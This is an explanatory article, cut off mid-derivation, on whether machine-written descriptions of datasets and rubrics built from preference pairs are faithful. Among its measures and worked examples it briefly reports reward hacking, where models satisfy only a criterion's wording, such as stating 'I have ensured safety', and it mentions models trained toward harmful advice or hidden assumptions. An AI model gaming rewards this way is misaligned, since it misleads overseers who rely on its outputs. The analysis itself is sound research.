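# Checking Whether Machine-Written Summaries of a Dataset Faithfully Describe It

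## How does a summary of a dataset become a training target?

A dataset description is a short text that states what a large collection of documents contains, or how two collections differ. People used to write these descriptions after reading or counting, but now they often have a language model read some of the documents and describe the patterns it finds. A description is faithful when it is true of the whole collection, including the documents the model didn't read. A mistake in a description used in a report misinforms its readers. Developers have also begun to turn descriptions into scoring rules for training other models, where a mistake can do more harm because the new model learns to act on it.

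People use models to summarize datasets mainly because of the volume of data. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) observed in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* that finding a new pattern can require scanning thousands of examples, more than a person can manage. Their system could find things that specialists had missed. For example, several research teams had used a well-known dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones, but the system correctly described it as a contrast between movie reviews and plot summaries.

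Older statistical tools can process large datasets, but a person still has to interpret the output. A word count may show that "study" and "according" appear more often in one set of texts, but not whether those texts cite research or mock it. Topic models, which group documents by the words that tend to occur together, return lists of keywords. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Datasets in Words* that weights over a large vocabulary do not explain an abstract idea, and that the top words of a topic are sometimes unrelated. They instead use *predicates*. A predicate is a property stated in plain words, such as "discusses the U.S. Election", that is true or false of a single text. Each text can be scored 1 if the predicate is true and 0 if it is false, so the texts with that property can be counted. A *claim* is one checkable statement built on a predicate, for example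 that texts in collection A discuss the election more often than texts in collection B.

A readable summary can still tell a reader very little. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) had 120 people answer questions before and after exploring a collection with one of four tools. Half worked on summaries of US congressional bills and half on two thousand machine-written summaries of science fiction stories. Topics from language models were easier to read than keyword lists, and on average they led to answers that raters preferred, but on specialised material they were too generic to teach users much. TopicGPT, one of the tools, produced only four topics for the two thousand stories, although the researchers had built the stories around 16 themes. This is a failure of *coverage*, which is how much of a dataset's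 content a description captures.

### Preference pairs, rewards and rubrics

The collections that matter for training come from *preference pairs*. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt and a label recording which one somebody preferred. If collection A holds the preferred answers and collection B holds the rejected ones, we can study what people like by asking how A differs from B.

Developers collect such pairs to train models by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical *reward*, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. In mathematics or programming, a short piece of code can calculate the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running tests. No such code exists for a letter of condolence, so developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a second network on the preference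 pairs to output a single score. That score doesn't show why one answer did better than another.

A *rubric* opens up that score. The word comes from education, where teachers grade work against written criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, carry it over to language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that an examiner can apply independently and reproducibly. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the arithmetic. For a prompt x, an answer y and criteria c₁ to c_K:

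reward(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here s is the score on one criterion, often 1 if the criterion is met and 0 if not, and w is that criterion's weight. Another language model usually assigns the score.

Experts can write a rubric by hand, but this is expensive. It is cheaper to have a model read preference pairs and describe how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones. Using that description as the rubric turns a summary of the data into a training target.

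### The chain, and where errors get in

Suppose a company holds 1,000 preference pairs from users of its chat assistant, and the two answers in each pair differ in length. A *proposer*, the model that reads samples and writes candidate claims, sees 20 of the pairs and writes that preferred answers "cite sources, are warmer and are shorter". A count over all 1,000 pairs would give the *validity*, or V, of each of these three predicates, which is the share of preferred answers (A) that satisfy the predicate minus the share of rejected answers (B) that do.

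| Predicate | Preferred answers (A) | Rejected answers (B) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| cites sources | 40% | 20% | +0.20 |
| is warm | 51% | 50% | +0.01 |
| is the shorter of the two | 40% | 60% | −0.20 |

The claim about sources is right. The claim about warmth describes a negligible effect, and the claim about length is backwards, because users preferred the longer answer in 600 of the 1,000 pairs. Readers can't tell this from the wording of the claims.

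Labels can cause problems before any model reads the dataset, because a label may record something other than a person's preference. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for writing rubrics automatically, the rubric writer receives a stronger response from a teacher model and a weaker one from the model in training. The label then records which model wrote the response, so any habit of the teacher model can be mistaken for quality.

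The next step is to choose a sample of texts for the proposer to read. In 2022 Zhong and colleagues showed their proposer five texts from each side, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. For some prompts they also picked the texts that a classifier could most confidently assign to one side. This helps a proposer see the difference between the sides, but also makes that difference look clearer than it is. Models can now read far more at a time, but developers still sample. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025), a system that covers every step from preference pairs to a trained model, drew its rules from 256 random pairs in a training set of about 33,000, less than 1% of the set.

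Chance alone can easily make a summary misleading at this stage. In about one in eight random draws of 20 pairs from the invented data, users will have preferred the shorter answer in most of the pairs. A proposer that described such a draw with perfect accuracy would still get the length claim backwards. The risk is higher for warmth. If warmth in one answer of a pair has no bearing on warmth in the other, nearly one draw in four will have at least three more warm answers among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones.

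The proposer can also misdescribe the texts. Even after extra training for the task, the 2022 proposer sometimes produced claims that were unrelated to the data or focused on a single text. A proposer may leave out a difference that matters more than any it includes. It also usually omits the size of each difference, so a 20-point gap and a 1-point gap look equally important.

Turning the description into a rubric changes its meaning, and this is perhaps the easiest error to overlook. A description might state that 40% of preferred answers cite sources, compared with 20% of rejected ones. If the rubric then says "The answer cites sources", that criterion applies to every answer, including a reply to someone who asked for a limerick, and 60% of the preferred answers would fail it. "Shorter" raises a different difficulty because it compares two answers, while a rubric often has to score one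 answer alone. Somebody must replace it with "is concise" or "has fewer than 200 words", both of which change the proposer's original claim.

A rubric's criteria can also be weighted. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early statement of the method, calls for ranking them by importance, with factual correctness above style. A summary that doesn't give the sizes of the patterns it describes provides no basis for such a ranking. Wang and Xiong avoided ranking their extracted rules. They merged them into a list 1–2% as long as the original and took the plain average.

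After that a *checker*, the model or person that decides whether a predicate holds for a given text, applies the rubric to new answers. It can simply be wrong, or inconsistent. Wang and Xiong had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, judge the same answers against the same rules 100 times over with some randomness switched on. On average 83.6% of its verdicts agreed with its own majority verdict for the rules from their main dataset. They read this as a high degree of consistency. It still means that about one verdict in six went the other way, and a coin would reach about 54% on the same measure. (For training they switched the randomness off, which makes the verdicts repeatable without making them correct.)

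They also told the checker to pass an answer only if it was concise as well as compliant with the rule, and they report that the trained model did worse without this instruction. The instruction may well have been sensible, but it made every part of the reward depend on brevity, regardless of what the preference data showed about length. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training withstands erroneous rewards, but it still counts a strong dependence on the checker as a drawback of using rubrics.

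Last, training raises the score by any available means. Shan and Shao describe models that satisfy only the wording of a criterion, for instance by stating "I have ensured safety" without doing so. This can happen even with a faithful rubric. If the rubric is unfaithful, a model that honestly follows its false claims also moves away from the preferences in the data. Suppose each of the three invented criteria is worth one point, and a checker that never errs compares the answers in each pair on length. Preferred answers then average 0.40 + 0.51 + 0.40 = 1.31 points, and rejected answers 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.30. The backwards claim about length has cancelled the correct one about sources, so the reward barely distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. A model can raise its score as easily by shortening its answers, which the data don't support, as by citing more sources.

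The chain can still work. Wang and Xiong trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with their rule score added to an ordinary learned reward. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length, it won 21.6% of the time, against 16.8% for the best comparison model without the rules. The result shows that the rules helped on the whole, which they could do even if several of them were false.

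### Contrastive rubrics in use

AutoRule produces one list of rules for an entire dataset. Other systems use the same contrast between preferred and rejected answers to write a separate rubric for each prompt. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a large public collection of rubrics this way, keeping only those that let a model pick the answer labelled as preferred. They then used judgments based on such rubrics to train models to follow instructions and answer medical questions.

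In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split rubric writing into two stages. A model first examines each answer on the dimensions relevant to the prompt, such as logical consistency or safety, and must support every judgment with a quotation from the text. It then compares its judgments of the two answers and writes a short rubric that explains the preference. The team trained a smaller model to write rubrics on 3,000 examples produced this way, then gave its rubrics to an untuned 8-billion-parameter judge. The judge picked the preferred answer 85.8% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. A judge of the same size averaged 79.0% with rubrics written in a single step and 76.4% with no rubric.

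According to the team, the gap exists because one-step rubrics often come from the model's "generic priors", its general idea of a good answer, and fit the actual pair badly. This is plausible, though accuracy figures cannot prove it, and it would apply equally to a proposer that describes a whole dataset. In the invented case, "warmer" may not have come from any pair.

Another of the team's experiments gives a reason for caution about accuracy as a measure. Most examples in an existing rubric dataset had seven or more criteria. When the team randomly deleted one to three of them and retrained the judge, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points from 95.65%. The team concluded that many criteria were redundant. A false criterion could therefore also be in such a rubric without visibly lowering the score. The team has so far tested CDRRM only as a judge and leaves training a model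 on its rewards to future work.

Developers now use rubric rewards to train released models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on the model series of that name, the Chinese company DeepSeek writes that it has replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data for tasks without a checkable answer. The model being trained also grades the answers, so if it misreads a criterion, the error can affect both the answer and the grade. Shan and Shao also find rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, and note that developers often document these practices only in part. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether the criteria came from preference data or from somebody's general idea of a good answer.

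## What has to be true for a description of a dataset to be faithful?

A faithful description of how two collections differ has to meet several separate requirements. Each difference it states has to exist in the full collections, not only in the sample the proposer read, and has to be in the stated direction. The wording must not exaggerate the size of the difference or imply that a property is typical when only a few striking texts have it. Even if every claim is true, the description can still mislead by leaving out differences that matter.

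In the invented chat-assistant data, "shorter" gets the direction wrong, and "warmer" overstates the difference, since a reader will expect more than one extra warm answer in a hundred. If the preferred answers also contained fewer factual errors, the description would have missed that.

### Measuring a single difference

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the validity of a predicate as V = a − b, where a and b are the shares of texts in collections A and B that satisfy the predicate. This one number shows whether the collections differ, in which direction and by how much.

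A year earlier, Zhong and colleagues had used another measure, *classification accuracy* (CA). A judge sees one text drawn at random from each collection, without knowing which is which, and guesses that the text with more of the property came from A. CA is the chance that the guess is right. A claim that doesn't help tell the collections apart scores 0.5, and a claim that gets the difference backwards scores lower.

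The two measures turn out to be the same thing on different scales, provided that ties count as half. (The formal definition in the 2022 paper gives a tie nothing, but the automatic version that the team ran puts each question to the checker twice, with the texts swapped, and so gives it a half.) Let T be 1 if a text satisfies a yes-or-no predicate and 0 if it doesn't. The guess then scores 1 when only the text from A satisfies the predicate, 0 when only the text from B does, and ½ when both or neither do. All of these cases fit one expression:

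score = ½ × (1 + T(text from A) − T(text from B))

The average of T is a over collection A and b over collection B, so the average score is

CA = ½ × (1 + a − b) = (1 + V)/2

A direct count for the claim about sources gives the same result. A random preferred answer cites sources and a random rejected one doesn't in 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% of draws. The reverse happens in 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%, and the other 56% are ties. Each tie counts as half, so CA is 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60, which equals (1 + 0.20)/2. If ties scored nothing, this true claim would get 0.32 and look worse than guessing. Warmth has a CA of 0.505, and "shorter" has 0.40 as long as both answers respond to the same prompt. A random draw could pair answers to unrelated prompts, whose lengths aren't comparable.

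Real differences are often small. The 2023 team described five findings in detail, and V, based on crowdworkers' judgments, was between 0.08 and 0.16 for all of them. One finding, with a V of 0.09, was that Donald Trump's speeches on immigrants refer to illegal immigrants as criminals more often than Barack Obama's do. Someone who used this difference to guess the speaker would be right only about 55% of the time.

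### Two claims with the same score

V and CA both combine how often a property appears with how reliably it indicates the right side. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. It studies how two language models differ, using pairs of answers to the same prompts. For each pair, a judge model names the answer that shows the claimed behaviour more strongly, or replies that neither does. The *frequency* f is the share of pairs in which the judge names an answer. The *accuracy* acc is the share of those pairs in which it names the answer the claim predicts.

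Correct verdicts then make up f × acc of all pairs and wrong ones f × (1 − acc). Subtracting gives the net difference:

f × acc − f × (1 − acc) = f × (2·acc − 1)

If the judge names an answer only when exactly one of the two satisfies the predicate, this is V again. A claim about a rare behaviour, with f = 0.02 and acc = 1, has the same net difference of 0.02 as a claim about a common behaviour with f = 1 and acc = 0.51. In 1,000 pairs, the rare behaviour yields 20 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, while the common behaviour yields 510 correct and 490 wrong. As a rubric criterion, the rare behaviour would seldom affect the reward but would always push it the right way, whereas the common one would affect every comparison and be wrong in nearly half of them.

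The following values for the invented data assume that the two answers in a pair are independent of each other in whether they cite sources or are warm.

| Claim about preferred answers | V | CA | f | acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cite sources | +0.20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| are warm | +0.01 | 0.505 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| are shorter | −0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Reversing the length claim to "are longer" gives it a V of +0.20, the same as the claim about sources, although it misleads in 40% of the pairs where it applies, compared with 27% for the claim about sources. The warmth row depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Shares of 51% and 50% could also come from ten pairs in which only the preferred answer is warm and none in which only the other answer is. The answers would then rarely differ in warmth, but when they did, the warm one would always be preferred.

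Kempf and colleagues compared a small model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The claim that the new version gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 test prompts. The claim that its answers are shorter had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%. The net differences are 0.034 and 0.73, so the claim about length ranks higher, with a score about twenty times as large. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would care more about the harmful advice.

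### What a bare sentence suggests

Most descriptions contain no numbers. They consist of sentences like "preferred answers cite sources". Linguists call these *generics*, meaning statements about a group that don't specify how many of its members they cover. It is therefore unclear whether the example is true when 40% of preferred answers cite sources and 20% of rejected ones do.

What has to be true depends on how the description is read. Kochari, Van Rooij and Schulz (2020), in *Generics and Alternatives*, discuss an absolute reading, on which most members of a group must have the feature, and a relative reading, on which the feature only has to be more common in that group than in others. "Dutchmen are good sailors" can pass as true on the relative reading although few Dutch people sail well. The relative reading requires P(f|G) − P(f|not G) > 0, where G is the group and f here stands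 for the feature. This is the condition V > 0. The claim about sources is true on the relative reading but false on the absolute one.

Readers seem to lean strongly towards the absolute reading. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026), 175 students looked at counts of a feature in two invented groups of aliens and rated a sentence such as "Toabos sleep under trees" from −3 (very unjustifiable) to 3. The average rating was 1.40 when about 75% of the named group had the feature, −0.16 at 50% and −1.31 at 25%. The other group made little difference. The average was 0.11 when that group had the feature 20 points less often than the named group, and −0.15 when it had it 20 points more often. The share in the named group accounted for 66% of the variation in ratings, and the gap between the groups for 0.6%. The design capped the gap at 20 points, so a wider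 one might have counted for more, but the gap for sources is also 20 points. Many readers would probably take "preferred answers cite sources" to mean that most preferred answers do, when 60% of them do not.

Adding "more often" fixes the comparison but still leaves out the size of the difference. Models tend to drop such details. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 machine-written summaries of scientific texts against the originals. Three of the ten models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, broadened the conclusions in 26–73% of cases, while the Claude models did so least. The most common change was replacing a statement that gave a quantity with a generic one. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broadened conclusion. These models date from early 2025 or before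 and were summarising single papers, so the rates may not carry over to current proposers, but the same tendency is still worth checking for.

Readers may find it harder to tell typical from anecdotal when a feature is striking. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* reports three experiments in which people more readily accepted a generic about a high-impact feature, especially when the feature was rare. The evidence is mixed, because Hermans and colleagues found only a small effect of danger, and only for features that about half the group had. If the effect is real, "the model gives harmful advice" is the sort of sentence that people would accept at a frequency of 3.4% and then remember as a general truth. A description can avoid most of these problems by giving both shares, such as 40% against 20%, instead of V alone, which is the same for 95% against 75%.

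### Does telling two collections apart amount to summarising them?

*early 2022 paper round up*, a forum post, described the 2022 system as "summarizing differences" between collections of text. One commenter who liked the work thought this description was too strong. The commenter wrote that the system only produces a claim that works well for telling which collection a text came from, and that "it need not capture all or even most of the differences".

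This is correct for CA and V, and the same research group later built a test that shows it. For their 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues generated pairs of collections that differ in two ways. Collection A might be entirely in English and B entirely in French, while 60% to 100% of the texts in A are about sports and the same share of those in B are about art. "Is in English" gets the maximum score of 1 on both V and CA, even though it leaves out the topic. With GPT-4 as proposer, a system that picked the highest-scoring claim named the difference the researchers wanted in 15% of cases. Telling the proposer which kind of difference to look for raised this only to 27%.

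A claim can also distinguish two collections merely by correlating with the real difference between them. In the 2022 evaluation of 54 pairs of collections, the best output for seven pairs was only a correlate of the right answer, such as "people need shelter" where the true description was "there is an earthquake".

The best reply is that the objection applies to a single claim, and a description can contain many. Zhong and colleagues concede in the 2022 paper that one short sentence may not capture all the ways two collections differ, and they suggest reading further down the ranked list. To decide how far down to read, the commenter suggests training an ordinary classifier on the texts and working out how much of its performance the written claims explain. Suppose such a classifier picks the preferred answer in 70% of the invented pairs. The claim about sources gets 60%, so it explains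 half of the classifier's advantage over guessing, and the rest must come from something the description doesn't mention.

This is a useful check, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. In the English and French collections, the claim about language explains all of the classifier's performance, but the description still leaves out the topic. A longer list isn't necessarily more complete either, because its items can repeat each other. When the 2023 system compared airline reviews, it reported both "the rude and unprofessional attitude of the staff" and "the staff being rude and unhelpful". An incomplete description may be enough for someone who only wants to sort similar texts, but it isn't enough for a rubric writer, because a model in training will produce new kinds of answers, in which properties that used to occur together may no longer do so.

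The objection's phrase "most of the differences" assumes that differences can be counted, but text has no agreed units of variation. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found that they spoke freely of "the distribution" of a model's outputs but had no shared way of measuring it. One participant had asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether those stories were similar. The interviewees relied on what one of them called an "impression test", and they hoped to learn largely the same things from it: what the average output is like, how widely outputs spread, where they diverge, and which rare ones are outliers.

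A list of predicates with their V scores covers only part of this. V compares averages, so it can miss outliers, for the same reason that harmful advice ranked below brevity. Spread is even harder to capture, because "the stories are repetitive" isn't true or false of any single story. The 2022 team stopped its proposer from making statements about a whole group, since the checker could only judge individual texts. Someone who already knows what repeats can work around this with a predicate that applies to single stories, such as "has a dog named Fido".

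Completeness depends on which differences a reader cares about, and it has to be tested separately from truth. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) shows how far the two can diverge in descriptions of Formula 1 strategy decisions, where, unlike in preference data, a full list of the relevant facts exists. Among six models writing in Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of supported statements, 89%, by a very small margin. But it stated only 46% of the facts that mattered, and it ranked last on a score combining the two measures.

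A description can hardly be unfaithful to a set of texts for leaving out something the texts don't contain, even if it misses a fact about the model that wrote them. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model that its developers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither of the methods they tried reported this assumption, but the team found that it had never surfaced in the answers they had collected.

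### Vague predicates

All these measures treat a text as either satisfying a predicate or not, which roughly works for "cites sources" but not for "warm". The 2022 paper defines truth by readers' judgments, so one text is warmer than another if people consider it so, which in practice meant a majority of crowdworkers. The 2023 paper allows for degrees. Three workers each choose an answer on a scale from "certainly yes", scored 1, to "certainly no", scored 0, or answer "confusing", which counts as two votes of 0.5. For example, answers of "certainly yes", "likely yes" and "confusing" average (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or about 0.69.

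V then becomes a difference in average certainty. A value of +0.01 for warmth could mean that one more answer in a hundred is plainly warm, or that readers are very slightly more inclined to call each answer warm. The shares of 51% and 50% also depend on who the readers are. Stricter readers might find 20% and 22%, which would reverse the claim, but a change of readers probably wouldn't reverse a gap of 20 points. Comparing texts in pairs helps somewhat, because people can often say which of two answers is warmer without deciding whether either is warm. But "is warmer" is a different claim from "is warm". Preferred answers could be the warmer ones in 80% of pairs while every answer in both collections counts as warm, which gives "is warm" a V of zero.

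A model that applies such a word has to settle on one meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes this point about rubric terms like "objectivity", which political and theoretical traditions understand differently. More precise wording can make models agree with each other without bringing them closer to what people meant. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judge models disagreed most. On a dataset of rated summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with the human annotators.

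People may follow unwritten conventions. In one dataset that *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines, the top mark for factuality required an answer to be "entirely accurate". Human raters gave that mark to 50 of 120 answers, and an automatic judge gave it to 12 of 118. In two of the cases where the raters gave full marks, model judges found actual errors. Describing those labels as "top answers are entirely accurate" would match the written criterion but misstate what the raters did. When a description uses a vague predicate, a claim that it is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies which readers' judgment counts.

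### Relevance and cause

A faithful claim may still be useless. In the 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues give the example of comparing news from 2007 and 2008 to see how the topics changed. "Contains news from 2008" has perfect validity but doesn't help. For preference data, the equivalent would be "is the answer users chose". The team therefore rates relevance to the user's goal separately, from 0 to 2. When the proposer was given the goal, 79% of its claims got the top rating, compared with 52% when it wasn't. A claim's relevance can change with the user's goal even if the data stay the same.

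Causal truth is separate again, and easier to confuse with faithfulness. The same paper compares descriptions of happy moments written by women and by men. Women's more often mention children or family, with a V of 0.08. It doesn't follow that family matters more to women's happiness. Women might simply mention people of all kinds more often. (The crowdworkers might also have been quicker to see family in a text about activities they associate with women, in which case the difference itself would be partly an illusion.)

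For a rubric, the causal question is whether users chose answers because of the property. Suppose that users of the chat assistant cared only about thoroughness and paid no attention to sources. The 2,000 answers could then break down like this:

| Answers | Number | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| thorough, cite sources | 480 | 360 (75%) |
| thorough, no sources | 320 | 240 (75%) |
| not thorough, cite sources | 120 | 40 (33%) |
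| not thorough, no sources | 1,080 | 360 (33%) |

Sources appear in 400 of the preferred answers and 200 of the rejected ones, so V is still +0.20. But citing sources makes no difference among thorough answers or among the others. Kochari and colleagues describe the standard correction, which weights each background condition by its share of the whole dataset. Here 40% of answers are thorough, so the preference rate would be 0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 33%, or 50%, whether every answer cited sources or none did.

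"Preferred answers cite sources more often" is a faithful description of these data. But a model rewarded for citing sources would learn to add references that no user wanted. Counting would reveal the problem only if someone had recorded how thorough each answer was. Otherwise, finding out would require removing the citations from a batch of answers and asking users to choose again.

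## How do systems find and word the differences between two datasets?

To describe a difference between two datasets, a system has to find a pattern and put it into words, in either order. In the older approach, a language model reads some samples and writes candidate claims, and a checker then counts how often each claim is true. Newer systems often search all the data for numerical patterns first, then have a language model name only the patterns that separate the two datasets. The older approach can produce claims that are true only of the samples the model read, and the newer one can produce names that don't fit the patterns.

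### Propose, then check

The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues used GPT-3 as its proposer. The team gave it five texts from each group, followed by an unfinished sentence to complete, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3 tended to write too much. A typical ending was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", which makes two claims, the second about a whole group. The team therefore blocked words like "group" and cut the output off at the first comma or full stop, which is partly why the system's claims are so short.

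The team drew example texts from the 5% that a classifier assigned to one side most confidently, from the top 20%, and from the full collection, so some prompts contained clearer examples than others. They made ten random draws at each level, with two endings per draw, which gave 60 candidate claims.

A second model, UnifiedQA, checked each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each dataset, by answering whether the property was more true of the first text. It judged each pair in both orders, so describing one pair of datasets took 60 candidates × 400 pairs × 2 orders = 48,000 answers. The system ranked the candidates by classification accuracy (CA) and returned the best five. A sample of 400 pairs is enough to find large differences. For the invented claim about sources, whose true CA is 0.60, the estimate would fall between about 0.57 and 0.63 in 95% of runs. The same sample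 couldn't reliably distinguish the claim about warmth, whose CA is 0.505, from a claim with no truth in it.

Neither the proposer nor the checker had been trained for this task, and no suitable training data existed, so the team created some. It collected 302 properties, ranging from "loves school" to "supports universal healthcare", had GPT-3 write texts with each property, and paid crowdworkers to remove texts that lacked the intended property. The team then trained both models on the resulting groups of texts, whose differences were known in advance.

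For the main test, the team ran the system on 54 datasets built for yes-or-no classification, each with a human description of the "yes" class. They then rated the system's five best descriptions for each dataset by hand, without knowing which version of the system had produced them. The table shows the number of datasets for which at least one of the five matched the human description exactly or closely in meaning.

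| Proposer | Extra training | Checker | Same or close meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie (13 billion parameters) | no | no | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| GPT-3 Curie | no | yes | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| GPT-3 Curie | yes | yes | 33 of 54 (61%) |
| GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion parameters) | yes | yes | 41 of 54 (76%) |

Checking raised the result from 7% to 31% without any change to the proposer. The team didn't systematically test a trained proposer without a checker, so it's unclear how much the checker added after training, though it did help remove claims unrelated to the data. The 76% figure is also somewhat generous, because it counts a success if any of five descriptions is close, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which one that is.

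The human descriptions were not always right either. A dataset called SUBJ was supposed to test subjectivity, but the system described it as movie reviews and plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues then checked the 2004 paper that introduced the dataset. Its creators had collected 5,000 review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes as subjective sentences and 5,000 sentences from IMDb plot summaries as mostly objective ones. The system's description was more accurate than the official one, but it would have been counted wrong by a score based on agreement with the official one.

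In one case the team tested whether a difference affected a model's predictions. On a dataset of spam messages, the system reported that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". The researchers took ten of their own work messages that contained links and gave them to a classifier trained on that dataset. It labelled all ten as spam, but none of them once the researchers deleted the links. The checker was poor at recognising hyperlinks, and a simple rule would have done better. The proposer had found this difference mostly on its own, and a weak checker could easily have ranked it too low to be noticed.

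### Giving the proposer a goal

A system that looks for any difference between two datasets will often report one that nobody asked about. The D5 system, which Zhong and colleagues built in 2023, lets the user describe where the two datasets came from, who is asking and what they want to learn, such as how the side effects of two drugs differ in patients' own reports. A later version of GPT-3, called the proposer, receives this description along with samples from both datasets and lists possible differences. The system repeats this step with new samples until it has 60 candidates.

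To measure the effect of the goal, three of the researchers rated 400 proposed claims on 100 real problems without knowing which claims had been written with a goal. With a goal, the share of directly relevant claims rose from 52% to 79%, and the share of irrelevant claims fell from 32% to 12%. The ratings were subjective and the raters agreed only moderately, but each rater's scores led to the same conclusion.

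D5 also changed how the data are used. It assembled 675 problems with 4.4 million distinct texts and split every collection into two halves. The system may read only the exploration half, and evaluators test its claims on the validation half, so claims are tested on texts that were not used to find them. However, the system's automatic filter keeps or drops claims by running a significance test on the exploration half, which includes the texts that the proposer read. This gives an advantage to claims that fit those particular texts. The advantage is probably slight because each half contains thousands of texts, but confirming that requires testing the claims on the validation half.

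*VibeCheck* (Dunlap et al., 2024) applies a similar method to the outputs of language models. One model reads pairs of answers that two other models gave to the same prompts and proposes ways the answers differ, such as in tone or formatting. Judge models then score the pairs on each proposed difference. *VibeCheck* looks for differences that the judges agree on, that tell the two models apart, and that help predict which answer people prefer.

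These systems are now outdated. Current models follow instructions, read far more than five texts at once and check claims much better than UnifiedQA. But two of the design's limits don't depend on model quality. A difference that never appears in the proposer's samples can't become a candidate, and every candidate needs its own pass over the texts. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* that two later systems that check claims this way would each cost more than $500 and take 78 hours to run on 200,000 restaurant reviews. Their own method cost about $1 and took about 20 minutes.

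### Finding features before naming them

Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts from *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, in this case 1,536 of them, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Embeddings hold a lot of information, but a single number in the list rarely means anything to a person. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) re-expresses the list as a small set of active features that people can often name. For an embedding e, it computes

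z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₀) + b₁))

ê = W₂z + b₂

The first line multiplies the embedding by a learned table of weights, W₁, to give every feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces any remaining negative score with zero. The second line approximates the original embedding from the remaining scores. The b terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared distance between e and ê as small as possible. Because each text can use only a few features, this distance is smallest when each feature stands for something that recurs across many texts. For the restaurant reviews, the team used 1,024 features and allowed 32 to be active in each review.

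The method first uses the labels in the next step, where a regression predicts them from the features, with a penalty that sets most of the feature weights to zero. The team adjusts the penalty until the number of features with nonzero weights equals the number of claims it wants, usually 20. This step covers the whole training set and doesn't call a language model.

GPT-4o names only the features that the regression keeps. For each feature, it sees ten texts in which the feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and writes a concept present in the first ten and absent from the others. It does this three times with different texts. A cheaper model then looks for each proposed concept in 100 strongly and 100 weakly active texts, and the method keeps the name with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In the invented chat-assistant data, one feature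 might be active in answers with links and reference lists. The regression would keep this feature because it is active more often in preferred answers, and GPT-4o would probably call it "cites sources".

The wording depends heavily on which texts the naming model is given. When Movva and colleagues gave it only the top tenth of a feature's active texts on a small set of Wikipedia articles, the names were too narrow, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that responds to European leaders in general. They widened the range to the top fifth for that set and to the top half for a set of congressional bills. They acknowledge that this is a judgment call, since how specific a name should be depends on what the user needs. The choice matters a lot for a rubric, because "cites peer-reviewed studies" and "cites sources" could both name the same feature but would reward different answers.

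### How much predictive power can a name lose?

The regression shows that a feature predicts the label, but a reader of the description sees only the feature's name, so the name must predict the label too. Movva and colleagues prove a bound, which they call a triangle inequality, on how much predictive power can be lost in going from the feature to its name.

Let Z be 1 if the feature is active in a text and 0 if it isn't. Let Ẑ be 1 if the text contains the named concept and 0 otherwise. Let Y be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, such as 1 for a preferred answer and 0 for a rejected one. The predictiveness of the feature is the gap between the average outcome with it and without it:

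S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

S(Ẑ) is the same gap for the concept. In the invented data, 400 of the 600 answers that cite sources are preferred, compared with 600 of the 1,400 that don't. The gap is 67% − 43%, or about 0.24. It always has the same sign as V, but the two differ because V compares how often the property appears in preferred and non-preferred answers, while S compares how often answers with and without the property are preferred.

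Precision here is the share of texts with the concept in which the feature is active. Recall is the share of texts with an active feature that contain the concept. The inequality then states that

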